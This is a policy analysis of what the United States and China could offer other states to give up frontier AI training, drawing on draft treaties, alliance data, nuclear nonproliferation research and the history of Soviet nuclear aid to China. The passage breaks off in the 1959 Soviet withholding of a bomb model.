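# What the United States and China Could Offer Other States to Forgo Frontier AI

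## The two alliance networks and the request to forgo frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the large training runs that produce them. The United States and China lead in building it. The two governments held a dialogue on AI in 2026, but no agreement between them limits frontier AI. If they agreed on a limit, other states would have to accept it too, or those states could build what the two leaders had given up. Each power would need something to offer them in return. The United States is bound by treaty to defend more than fifty allies. China has one such ally, North Korea, and otherwise relies on partnerships built on trade, loans and technology.

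How much third states matter depends on how long a lead would last. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years.

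A third state could undo the limit without a leading AI company of its own if it had chips, or a tenant with chips. Researchers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), roughly the number of chips multiplied by their working speed and by the time they run. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at half its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. A cluster of 100,000 would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the draft treaty, in under three hours. A thousand would take about twelve days. Better algorithms also cut the computation needed for a given capability to about a third each year, by an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. After four years at that rate, the same result would take 1/81 of the computation, so more states could achieve it.

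### What a state might give up

The lightest commitment is to report where large computing clusters are, who owns them and how many chips they hold. A state could go further and let inspectors, cameras or power meters monitor what the chips are doing. It could also promise that its own companies and laboratories will not train models above a set amount of computation, though they could still run existing ones. The heaviest commitment is to host no frontier training at all, which also rules out renting data centres to foreign developers for training. A country with cheap power, large data centres and few AI researchers would mainly be giving up hosting.

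A state forgoes frontier AI when it accepts a verifiable commitment not to train or host it. Reporting and monitoring are needed to verify the commitment, but accepting them alone does not count as forgoing frontier AI. An inducement is a benefit, not a threat or penalty, that another state offers in return for such a commitment.

Governments have more often asked states to avoid a rival's technology than to forgo frontier AI. For the United States, The Diplomat's *How the US Could Undermine Its Biggest Advantage Over China*, published in 2025, reports that most US allies have kept the Chinese company Huawei out of their 5G networks, and that the Netherlands and Japan have limited their chip exports to China. These measures don't stop anyone from training a large model. A country can ban Huawei and still build a frontier laboratory with Nvidia chips, or use only Chinese equipment and forgo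 frontier AI. Washington and Beijing could jointly ask a third state to stop training frontier models, but they could hardly jointly ask it to avoid each other's products.

Published proposals for an international limit concern training, while the offers governments made in 2025 and 2026 mostly concern which supplier a state chooses. The main examples are Pax Silica, the US-led grouping on AI supply chains launched in December 2025, and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in Shanghai in July 2026 at China's initiative. Neither requires its members to give up frontier training.

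US allies already find it difficult to take sides between the United States and China. *Fit for Purpose?*, a Stimson Center study by Preble, Grieco and Ashford, surveyed foreign policy experts in 24 allied countries, Israel and Taiwan during 2025. Almost two-thirds agreed that the alliance with the United States makes it harder to do business with China. About a fifth of those in the Indo-Pacific, and a quarter in Latin America, saw great-power competition as the biggest long-term threat to their country. Respondents were recruited through referrals, so the percentages are only indicative. Still, they suggest that a request from both powers at once would spare allies a choice between them that many dread, whatever its other drawbacks.

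### What three proposals ask and offer

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a member state would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) and move it into declared facilities, which would be continuously verified on site. Nobody on its territory could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility. The draft exempts smaller clusters because even sixteen H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Companies had already trained models above the upper limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Members could keep using existing models.

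The other parties would also have little say in the agreement. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, which could amend the agreement by consensus. Other parties could send recommendations, but the council would not have to adopt them. The United States and China would, however, pay the regular budget.

In return, Scher and colleagues mention "security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", but they don't say what the security would consist of. They describe the supply of chips in more detail. Chip sales between members would carry a presumption of approval and sales to outsiders a presumption of denial, while sales of chip-making equipment would need the council's consent even between members. A state that withdrew would have to give up its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment during a twelve-month notice period.

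The commentary also lists as an incentive that members could own and make chips without provoking a "protective response". The draft would allow states to sabotage, seize or, as a last resort, attack the hardware of anyone developing superintelligence. This incentive is therefore the removal of a threat, and a government weighing the offer would probably see it that way. Scher and colleagues do not rely much on inducements. They expect nearly all states to join once leaders understand the risks, and would turn to sanctions where stronger incentives prove necessary. If they are right about how leaders will come to see the risks, it hardly matters that the offer is so limited. But a government that doubts the danger, or thinks it remote, would be giving two foreign powers a veto over its larger training runs in exchange for chips and an undefined promise of security.

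*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) asks less of states. Its Secure Chips Agreement borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which suppliers may export nuclear material only to states that accept international safeguards. Participating countries would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that regulate frontier training and satisfy an international AI agency. A compliant state would accept reporting and monitoring but could still buy chips in bulk and train frontier models. In Belfield's account, the usual threshold for extra scrutiny is 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training.

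The chips are both the reward and the means of enforcement. Each generation goes out of date within a few years or even months, so a state cannot become independent by stockpiling them, and suppliers can reconsider whether to sell with every new order. Belfield also expects members to refuse to supply a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers with lax rules. He concedes that big importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent the restrictions, and that critics may attack the scheme, as they attack the NPT, for dividing states into those allowed a dangerous capability and those denied it.

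Belfield thinks China would probably stay outside the agency, which is a harder problem because denial works only if the refused state cannot buy chips elsewhere. In 2024 he cited assessments that a home-grown rival supply chain was years if not decades away, but a year later Scher and colleagues noted that China had an emerging one that produced some notable AI chips. If China sold to the countries that the suppliers turn away, asking a country to regulate training would in practice mean asking it to choose a side.

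Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, mainly discusses how a limit on training computation should end. He assumes that China and the members of NATO sign it. He expects them to pressure other states, and describes nothing they might offer. His assumed signatories leave out Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, three of the five places that Belfield lists as holding the key steps in the chip supply chain. The other two, the United States and the Netherlands, belong to NATO.

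Finke shows why the United States and China would value a third state's signature. He recommends letting any party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He bases this period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took around four months, and the signatories need time to stay ahead. He would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Each capable state that stays out therefore gives the United States and China a reason to keep the option of withdrawing from their agreement with each other, and an inducement that brings such a state in also makes that agreement harder to leave.

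### Counting the allies

The security that each power could offer depends on the promises it has already made. A treaty ally has a ratified mutual defence treaty with the power. A partner may receive weapons, money, training or technology, but no treaty obliges the power to defend it. The American title "major non-NATO ally" can confuse the two, because it brings privileges in buying arms but no commitment to defend the holder.

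| Region | Treaty | Parties besides the United States | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and Canada | North Atlantic Treaty, 1949 | 31 states | Totals from before 2023 omit Finland and Sweden |
| Pacific | ANZUS, 1951 | Australia, New Zealand | Washington suspended its obligations to New Zealand in 1986 |
| Pacific | Bilateral treaty, 1951 | Philippines | Some lists give only its "major non-NATO ally" title |
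| Pacific | Bilateral treaty, 1953 | South Korea | |
| Pacific | Bilateral treaty, 1960 | Japan | Replaced a treaty of 1951 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Rio Treaty, 1947 | About 17 states | Disputed status of Cuba and Venezuela |

Armbruster and Friedman (2022), in *Who is an ally, and why does it matter?*, count 51 US treaty allies with a combined population of more than 1.4 billion. Adding Finland and Sweden, which have since joined NATO, would make 53. Other published totals range from 46, in The Diplomat, to 67, a count by the political scientist Michael Beckley reported in The Week's *The U.S. is obliged to go to war for 67 countries*. SOFREP, a military news site, gives the State Department's figure as 54, or 55 with Montenegro.

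Much of the spread comes from what each author counts as a commitment. Beckley counts "other deals" as well as treaties, and his list includes Israel. The Stimson Center's *Assessing American Alliances Interactive Map Guide & FAQ* (2026) counts signed executive agreements if they clearly oblige the United States to defend another party. Armbruster and Friedman count only ratified treaties still in operation, so they leave out the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, which disbanded a few years after the Vietnam War. This excludes Thailand, which many writers call the fifth American ally in the Pacific. Thailand's claim to be an ally also rests on a 1962 joint statement that The National Interest (2024) describes as vague.

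Lapsed and suspended obligations explain more of the difference. New Zealand declared itself a nuclear-free zone in 1984 and closed its ports to American nuclear-powered submarines. Two years later, Washington announced it was suspending its treaty obligations (24/7 Wall St., 2024). Armbruster and Friedman still count New Zealand, but not Venezuela, whose opposition government rejoined the Rio Treaty in 2019 while Nicolás Maduro's government controlled the country. Cuba appears on the State Department's list, although the other American states excluded its government from the inter-American system in 1962.

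The Rio Treaty adds more to the number of US treaty allies than to what Washington can offer. Armbruster and Friedman call it arguably moribund. In the survey by Preble and colleagues, Latin American respondents thought that every US reassurance measure except joint exercises made their country less secure. Without the Rio states, 36 treaty allies remain, or 35 if New Zealand is excluded because of its suspension. Even among these allies, the wording of the treaties varies, as does governments' confidence in them.

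Several of the states that matter most to a limit on AI have no such treaty. Taiwan lost its own after Washington recognised Beijing in 1979. American law provides for arms sales to Taiwan but does not oblige the United States to fight for it. Belfield nonetheless lists Taiwan among the "allies" that control the chip supply chain, and its largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. Scher and colleagues would handle Taiwan's disputed status as the nuclear regime does. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States. Israel receives more than $3 billion a year in American aid but has no formal American commitment to its defence. Singapore's 1971 multilateral defence arrangement is with Australia, Malaysia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, not the United States. India, Saudi Arabia, the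 United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman also have no defence treaty with the United States.

States without a defence treaty can't be sure whether the United States would fight for them. It sent more than 500,000 troops to Saudi Arabia after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, though no treaty required it. In 2022 it gave Ukraine tens of billions of dollars in aid but kept its own forces out of the war. For a Gulf monarchy or Taiwan, a binding defence commitment would be a new benefit, and potentially a large one. Japan and Poland already have one, so Washington could offer them only a firmer version of it or a different benefit.

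China's only alliance is its 1961 treaty with North Korea. North Korea is a discouraging example for agreements based on restraint, since it is the only state to have invoked the NPT's withdrawal clause. According to The Diplomat, Chinese leaders have chosen to avoid other alliances because they fear these would limit China's freedom of action or drag it into other countries' wars. China instead forms strategic partnerships, which come in several grades and carry no duty to defend the partner. Unless it abandons that policy, China will have to offer other states something other than a defense commitment in return for forgoing frontier AI.

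## When a promise can buy restraint

A state that forgoes frontier AI gives up its capacity first and collects most of its reward later. No court can force the United States or China to keep a promise, so the state has to judge how likely the promise is to hold and how badly off it would be if the promise failed. It then has to compare the offer with what it could achieve by building frontier AI itself. It should accept if

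qB − (1 − q)L ≥ sV − C

The left side is what the state can expect from the deal. B is the benefit offered, q is the chance that the giver keeps its promise, and L is the state's loss if the giver breaks it after the state has given up its capacity. The right side is what the state can expect from its own programme, where s is the chance of success, V the value of success and C the cost.

As an example with invented numbers, let B = 4, L = 1, s = 0.3, V = 10 and C = 1. The programme is then worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. The deal is worth 4q − (1 − q), or 5q − 1, which reaches 2 when q is 0.6, so the state accepts only if it thinks the promise is at least 60% likely to hold. If the benefit falls to 2, the deal is worth 3q − 1, and the state accepts only if it is certain the promise will hold. The table changes one number at a time.

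| Change to the example | Lowest acceptable chance that the promise holds |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Benefit falls from 4 to 2 | 100% |
| Loss from a broken promise rises from 1 to 4 | 75% |
| Programme's chance of success falls from 0.3 to 0.1 | 20% |
| Programme's cost rises from 1 to 2 | 40% |

Export controls can lower a programme's chance of success, and sanctions can raise its cost. Either may lead a state to accept a promise it would otherwise turn down. So when a state holds back, an observer can't tell from that alone whether a promised benefit or a threat was the cause.

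Some of these quantities depend on what other states do. The benefit includes only what the state would not have received without the deal. The value of success may rise once the United States and China stop, because a third state that continued could become the only owner of the most capable systems.

Ukraine shows how much a state can lose when a promise fails. In 1994 it agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and the United States, Britain and Russia gave it security assurances in the Budapest Memorandum. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. About 30% of Ukrainians wanted to keep the weapons in 1994, according to *Assurances Are Not Guarantees*, an article in the *Yale Journal of International Affairs*, and by December 2024, 73% wanted to restore them. Moscow had kept operational control of the warheads, so Ukraine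 may have given up less than those figures suggest, but other governments could still conclude that it is risky to give up a powerful technology in return for assurances.

### Five tests of an offer

Whether an inducement can satisfy the condition depends on five questions.

- Does the receiver value the benefit? A defence pledge is worth a great deal to a state that fears invasion and much less to one that wants AI for economic growth.
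- Can the giver deliver it? A government may lack the chips, money or troops, or may need the consent of its legislature or of a private company.
- Is it conditional? The giver can withhold a conditional benefit from states that do not keep their side of the bargain. Otherwise a state could collect the benefit and go on training frontier models.
- Is it revocable? The giver can take back a revocable benefit even after the receiver has kept its side. The easier that is, the lower the receiver will put q.
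- Does it weaken the restraint it pays for? Advanced chips or training methods could raise the chance that the receiver's own programme succeeds later.

A supplier that can cut off a state that cheats can usually cut off one that complies, so most conditional benefits are also revocable. A giver could avoid this by depositing several years of payments with a neutral body, which would release each instalment when inspectors reported that the state had complied. A state that cheated would get nothing more, and the giver could not take the money back. This would not work for a promise to fight on the state's behalf, which cannot be deposited.

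### Sharing technology instead of paying

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a race between a leader and a laggard. In each period, either side can pay for research, which sometimes yields a discovery and occasionally causes an accident that hurts both sides. Each discovery brings ordinary benefits and has a small chance of being transformative AI, the breakthrough that ends the race. From then on, the winner gains and the loser suffers in every period.

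In the bargain under study, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older piece of knowledge, so the gap stays the same. If the leader fails to share, or the laggard starts researching, the bargain ends for good and the race resumes. While the bargain lasts, the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, the laggard receives tested technology without paying to develop it, and both suffer fewer accidents.

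Whether both sides accept depends on the size of the gap. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical cases, winning has a payoff of 1 per period and losing has a payoff of -4. A laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. With a gap of two, both sides prefer the bargain. At three or more, the leader would rather stop sharing because it will probably win anyway. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. If losing has a payoff of -1 instead, the leader refuses to share at any gap, because losing is not bad enough to make sharing worthwhile.

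They find a different pattern, the Hopeless Laggard effect, when ordinary discoveries are worth less. A laggard that is far enough behind then stays out of the race. Either the leader still shares technology to avoid the accidents that the laggard's research would cause, or racing isn't worth the expense even without a deal.

A country with a strong laboratory can ask for a lot, while one with no prospect of building frontier AI may be offered little, however willing it is to sign. A government that expects such bargaining therefore has a reason to start a programme, or exaggerate one, before the talks begin. *Securing guarantees*, Phillips's dissertation on nuclear proliferation, argues that nuclear programmes can strengthen great powers' commitments to the states that run them.

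Sharing technology can persuade a laggard to stop racing even when payments would fail. A laggard that accepts regular payments and does no research falls further behind with each discovery the leader makes. Eventually it can no longer mount a serious race, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard expects this, so it would resume racing just before that point. The leader expects that too, so it would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at every earlier stage, so the two never make the deal. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take it and keep racing. Sharing technology avoids the problem by keeping the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the deal.

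Payment does hold in some versions of the model, including a few where sharing does not. It is most likely to hold when discoveries come slowly, because the payments then last long enough to be worth having. For sharing, the Goldilocks range appears only if any single discovery is unlikely to be the breakthrough. The bargain is therefore hardest to sustain when transformative AI is close, which is also when a limit would matter most.

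The model has only two players, and the leader keeps racing towards the breakthrough even if the laggard stops. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would stop too. Payments should therefore be more durable than in the model, because the gap would no longer widen while the laggard stood still. This advantage would shrink if the third state had to dismantle its large clusters while the two powers kept theirs, because the third state could not quickly resume development.

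Stafford and Trager also examine the case where the leader cannot see whether the laggard is researching in secret. The bargain then fails for some values of the model's parameters but holds without monitoring for others. This happens, for instance, when the breakthrough is many periods away or accidents would be very harmful, because the laggard would not benefit from cheating. A limit on frontier AI would still need verification, since nobody knows which case describes the real world.

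The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a historical example. By the end of 1966 the two superpowers had agreed that it should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Many states without the bomb objected to a permanent division into haves and have-nots, and from the second half of 1967 Washington and Moscow revised the text. The revised Article III requires that inspections not hamper economic development, and Article IV commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology.

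The historian Dane Swango, whom Stafford and Trager cite, rejects the idea that the NPT traded nuclear help for a promise not to build the bomb. The United States had not committed itself to helping states that renounced the bomb, and it shared nuclear technology with some that stayed outside the treaty, so joining added little for them. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers made their help conditional on non-proliferation agreements, and Gibbons (2020) found that the prospect of such help then persuaded some states to join the NPT. The offer seems to have produced more restraint once states could no longer get the same help without such an agreement.

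Civil nuclear aid may also have undermined the restraint it was meant to secure. Stafford and Trager cite three studies that link it to later efforts to get the bomb, although one of them also finds that joining the NPT makes a weapons programme less likely. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that civil programmes seldom have that result. Both positions could be right if aid makes a bomb easier to build but also gives the state a supply of fuel and equipment that it doesn't want to lose.

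### Resources, access and profits

A power could offer three kinds of benefit to a state that forgoes frontier AI: the resources needed to develop AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the profits. This classification comes from *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

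Resources include computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. Many governments want them because they reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. They are also the benefits most likely to weaken a commitment to forgo frontier AI, since a cluster provided to run hospital software could also contribute to a training run. Inspectors would have to monitor the donated resources as well as those the state already had. Teaching people technical skills is even harder to reconcile with a limit, because the provider cannot take back what they have learned.

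Access can come through ordinary applications, through programming interfaces that connect a customer's software to a model on the provider's computers, or through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A provider can shut off an interface within minutes, so it can make access conditional. It can't recall an open-weight model that a state has already downloaded, or withhold a published one from a state that cheats. Customers also learn little about building a model from using its interface. In Stafford and Trager's terms, interface access resembles a payment, so the customer can fall further behind while using it.

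Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI anyway. When they wrote, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were already available in most countries, so an offer of ordinary access would add almost nothing to B. A worthwhile offer would have to include things customers can't simply buy, such as guaranteed supply in a shortage, lower prices or early use of the best models.

The third kind covers cash transfers, equity in AI companies and a global development fund financed from AI profits or taxes. Money weakens restraint less directly than chips do, though a state can spend it on chips if it finds a seller. Regular payments are easy to make conditional but must be approved again each year. Company shares would keep paying without yearly approval, although the company's home government could still freeze them.

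Their report also points out that powerful states could use shared benefits to force weaker ones into policies that harm them, and that a government pursuing geopolitical aims may regard this as an advantage. The receiver will see this power as a reason to doubt the offer. A state that moves its tax office and hospitals onto a foreign model has more to lose each year from a broken promise, so L grows even if the giver's intentions stay the same.

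### Protection from the stronger power

None of these benefits deals with the fear that a power that keeps or regains frontier AI might use it against the states that gave it up. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study the related problem of how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained an overwhelming advantage. They doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, but a government that fears a rival will gain one might start a war to prevent it.

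One difficulty, called the power shift problem, is that America's behaviour today is weak evidence of how it would act if it were much stronger. A financial penalty that looks enormous now might look trivial after AI had multiplied the size of the economy. A second difficulty, the type shift problem, is that even a sincere promise may not last, because leaders change and those who stay may want more once they can take more.

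A public pledge helps only if the government that makes it would suffer for breaking it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country gained from it. Other governments can punish a broken promise only if the United States still needs something from them afterwards. The alternative, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, is a step that makes the feared action very difficult or impossible. Some of the mechanisms they consider depend on technology that does not exist. They conclude that reassurance is difficult if everyone is certain that the United States alone will gain the advantage, and more feasible if adversaries are unsure about its capabilities and intentions.

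A partner asked to forgo frontier AI probably trusts Washington more than an adversary does. But an adversary's alternative to trust is a war that could turn nuclear, so a modest increase in its confidence may be enough to keep the peace. A partner can ask for more because its alternative is to keep its laboratory.

If the United States and China both stopped training frontier models, neither should gain an overwhelming advantage from new ones, and a third state that joined them would mainly fear that the agreement would end. If it had dissolved its research teams, it could hardly rebuild them within the four months' notice that Finke proposes. Before accepting any amount of money, it might reasonably ask for a longer notice period or the right to keep a supervised research group.

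### What nuclear guarantees achieved

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of great powers asking other states to forgo a powerful technology. The United States and the Soviet Union both offered their allies extended deterrence, a promise to deter attacks on them, if necessary with the superpower's own nuclear weapons. Studies conflict on whether such promises reduced the allies' interest in building a bomb.

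*Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2013) combines a statistical analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. It finds that guarantees significantly reduce the tendency to seek nuclear weapons. *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work* (Narang, 2014) reports that this result covers exploring, pursuing and acquiring a weapon, but the earlier research it surveys is less encouraging. Two studies found that a pact with a nuclear power made a state less likely to acquire the bomb but had no significant effect on whether it pursued one. Two others found that states with such pacts were more likely to start a programme or acquire a weapon.

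In *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Reiter finds strong statistical evidence that stationing foreign nuclear weapons in a country reduces its motive to build its own, but very limited evidence that alliances do and none that foreign troops do. Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) study attacks by adversaries instead, and find that alliances with nuclear powers deter such attacks while stationed weapons add little. Both findings could be right, because the commitments that best deter adversaries may not be the ones that best reassure allies.

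Narang suggests that the design of the alliance explains some of the disagreement. His data contain 8,951 observations, each covering one state in one year between 1950 and 2001. In 2,245 of them, across 64 states, a nuclear power had a pact to defend the state. He finds that, among these protected states, those with more precise treaties and stronger joint military institutions tended to spend less on defence and were less likely to pursue the bomb. He describes the analysis as preliminary.

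Disagreement over how to classify cases adds to the uncertainty. Narang's introduction presents South Korea and Taiwan as states that did not pursue nuclear weapons, in large part because of American protection. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50* for the scholarly forum H-Diplo, lists both among the states that explored or pursued them despite that protection. Miller also notes that many datasets leave out West Germany's nuclear ambitions. So few countries have tried to build a bomb that reclassifying two or three could change a study's result.

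A more basic problem is that governments do not give guarantees at random. The United States protected states that faced serious threats, and such states have more reason to want a bomb. This selection effect can make a useful guarantee look useless or even harmful. Guarantees can also look more effective than they are, since a power may prefer allies that already share its aims and would have stayed non-nuclear without a treaty. The states that host stationed weapons are self-selected too, because, as Reiter points out, some threatened states refuse them for fear of being dragged into a war. And if Phillips is right that nuclear programmes can strengthen guarantees, part of the correlation exists because allies' nuclear ambitions led to the promises.

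The record of kept promises raises a similar difficulty. Narang cites one estimate that states honour their alliances less than 75% of the time in war, and an older one that they fail to defend their allies about 75% of the time. In the illustrative example, a state would accept the deal if it put q at 75% and refuse if it put q at 25%. But both figures probably understate how reliable alliances are in general. An aggressor is more likely to attack when it expects the victim's ally to stay out, so the promises tested in war tend to be the weak ones.

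### Gifts or threats of abandonment

The case studies support different accounts of how guarantees work. If guarantees worked by reassuring allies, with nothing asked in return, the best-protected states should have shown the least interest in nuclear weapons. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) argues that a state is willing to build nuclear weapons only if it faces a grave threat that a reliable ally does not cover. West Germany is hard to fit into this account. It had a treaty guarantee, hundreds of thousands of American troops on its soil, and physical access to American nuclear weapons stationed there, and its leaders still wanted their own.

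In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy (2015) examines West German policy from 1954 to 1969. He argues that an ally in danger can never be sure its protector will stay, so it wants both a guarantee and a bomb. To stop the ally from building one, the protector must threaten to withdraw its protection and also promise to maintain it if the ally complies. By his count, 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War, including several with large American garrisons. Protection often failed to remove the desire for a bomb, but it may still have discouraged some clients, since nobody knows how many of the 27 would have tried without it.

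Miller finds Gerzhoy's account of West Germany convincing but asks how much assurance is enough. Troops and consultation were apparently not sufficient, because West Germany became interested in nuclear weapons again after the Johnson administration dropped the Multilateral Force, a plan for a jointly controlled NATO nuclear fleet. Miller also asks why West Germany began seeking nuclear weapons if it could expect American pressure to stop, and suggests that Washington had no reputation for punishing allies' nuclear programmes before the 1970s.

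Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, is more sceptical of coercion. He doubts that a threat of abandonment can stop an ally from seeking nuclear weapons if it wants them because it fears abandonment. He studies West Germany, Japan and South Korea in detail and concludes that preventing interest in nuclear weapons is easier than removing it. Allies judge a guarantee mostly by the conventional troops that back it, and withdrawing those troops suddenly can lead allies to seek alternatives.

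South Korea illustrates his point. In 1977, after Jimmy Carter had campaigned on withdrawing American ground troops, a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that Washington extend to Seoul the nuclear umbrella it gave Japan. South Korea already had that protection, along with American nuclear weapons on its territory, but with the troops apparently about to leave, the existing promise was much less reassuring. This is only one case, but it fits poorly with Reiter's finding that stationed weapons matter and troops do not. American pressure between 1974 and 1976 had seemingly shut down South Korea's weapons programme and pushed the country into ratifying the NPT, but violations of the inspection rules continued into the early 1980s.

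Gerzhoy would answer Lanoszka that a conditional threat, unlike an unconditional withdrawal, leaves the ally a way to keep its protection. In the acceptance condition, the threat adds the loss of existing protection to C, the cost of an independent programme. It may also lower q, because an ally that has been threatened once will wonder when it will be threatened again. In the example, raising C from 1 to 2 cuts the required q from 60% to 40%, but the threat would backfire if it also pushed the ally's estimate of q below 40%.

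The evidence favours combining security guarantees with penalties. Guarantees probably reduced the demand for nuclear weapons on average, but in the hardest cases the United States also had to attach penalties to building them. Lanoszka thinks American pressure worked best when it used the ally's dependence on American trade and technology, because this did not call the military promise into question.

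### Which features carry over to AI

Lanoszka's point about timing should apply even more strongly to AI. Once a country has built large clusters and formed companies around them, its investors and employees will resist giving them up, so an offer made earlier faces less opposition. His point about economic leverage also applies well to AI, since most states depend on foreign chips and models.

Threatening to end an alliance can press a state to forgo frontier AI only if that state already has protection to lose. Washington could threaten to abandon Japan or Poland, though this would badly damage its reputation, but it could not make the same threat to the United Arab Emirates or India. China could make it only to North Korea.

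Substituting one good for another is the part of the nuclear bargain that applies least to AI. A nuclear guarantee can replace a national bomb because both deter attack. Frontier AI has military uses, but governments also want it for growth, science and public services, which no foreign army can supply. Stafford and Trager add that a half-finished bomb programme has almost no value, while each advance in AI brings benefits of its own. A state that stops short of the frontier therefore gives up income as well as security. A defence pledge, however credible, would compensate it for only part of V, and it would need money or access to AI to make up the rest.

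## Soviet nuclear aid to China and its withdrawal

The Soviet Union began helping China, then its junior ally, develop nuclear technology in 1954, and began helping it work towards a bomb in 1957. It cut off this help in 1959 and 1960, but China still tested a bomb in 1964. The case shows that a patron can stop sharing a dangerous technology but cannot take back the knowledge it has already shared.

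### From alliance to bomb programme

The Soviet Union and China signed a treaty of alliance in February 1950. Its defence clause covered aggression by Japan or any state associated with Japan, according to *USSR and PRC sign mutual defense treaty*, and each side promised to help the other "with all means at its disposal". Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, a history that draws on Chinese and Russian archives, read those words as a deliberate allusion to Soviet nuclear weapons. During the negotiations, Stalin showed Mao Zedong a film of the first Soviet atomic test and indicated that he could protect China with nuclear weapons. Mao's visit strengthened his resolve to acquire his own.

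In October 1954 Mao asked Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, for help with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev replied that Soviet weapons already protected China and that it should spend its money on economic growth. He offered only a small research reactor. Three months later the Chinese leadership approved a weapons programme anyway. Mao told them that China must succeed now that it had Soviet help, and that it could also succeed alone.

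Soviet aid at first included nothing openly military. Soviet specialists helped China build a reactor and a cyclotron near Beijing and prospect for uranium. Chinese physicists trained at a joint institute in Dubna, near Moscow, and China paid 20% of the institute's costs.

Khrushchev offered China more help in 1957. In June he defeated rivals in his own party, and Mao promptly supported him. On 15 October the two governments signed an agreement on defence technology. The Soviet Union promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, industrial equipment for enriching uranium, the uranium compound needed to start enrichment, and help with missiles.

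Even then, Moscow held back its best enrichment technology. Soviet lecturers could explain only a bomb design from 1951, and each could discuss only the part he was responsible for. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who led the Chinese side, concluded that the Soviets wanted China to copy outdated equipment and stay well behind. This arrangement resembles the bargain in Stafford and Trager's model, except that China never agreed to stop its own research in return.

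### The quarrels of 1958

In April 1958 the Soviet defence minister proposed a radio station in China for communicating with submarines in the Pacific. Moscow would pay 70% of the cost, about 110 million roubles. *The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958* (Pantsov and Pivovarov, 2024) shows that Mao wanted the station but insisted that China pay for it and own it. He would accept a loan and technical advice, but not Soviet investment.

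A worse quarrel followed in July, after China asked for help building up its navy. The Soviet ambassador proposed a joint fleet based in Chinese ports, with each side contributing half. Mao was furious and asked whether Moscow would help only if China accepted joint management. Khrushchev flew to Beijing, denied ever wanting a joint fleet and blamed the ambassador for confusing the message.

Later that summer, without consulting Moscow, China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the Nationalist government in Taiwan. The Soviet government publicly extended nuclear protection to China twice during the crisis, but Khrushchev resented having to answer for an attack he had not known about. Then an American-made Sidewinder missile, fired by a Taiwanese aircraft, landed in China without exploding. Moscow asked to study it, but China kept it for months and then sent it without a crucial part of its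 heat-seeking guidance system.

### The withheld bomb and the recall of experts

Soviet officials had begun to delay delivery of the teaching model. They asked China to build a secure storeroom for it and then found fault with the storeroom. According to one Russian account, the model and its documents sat in guarded railway wagons for about half a year while nobody gave the order to send them.

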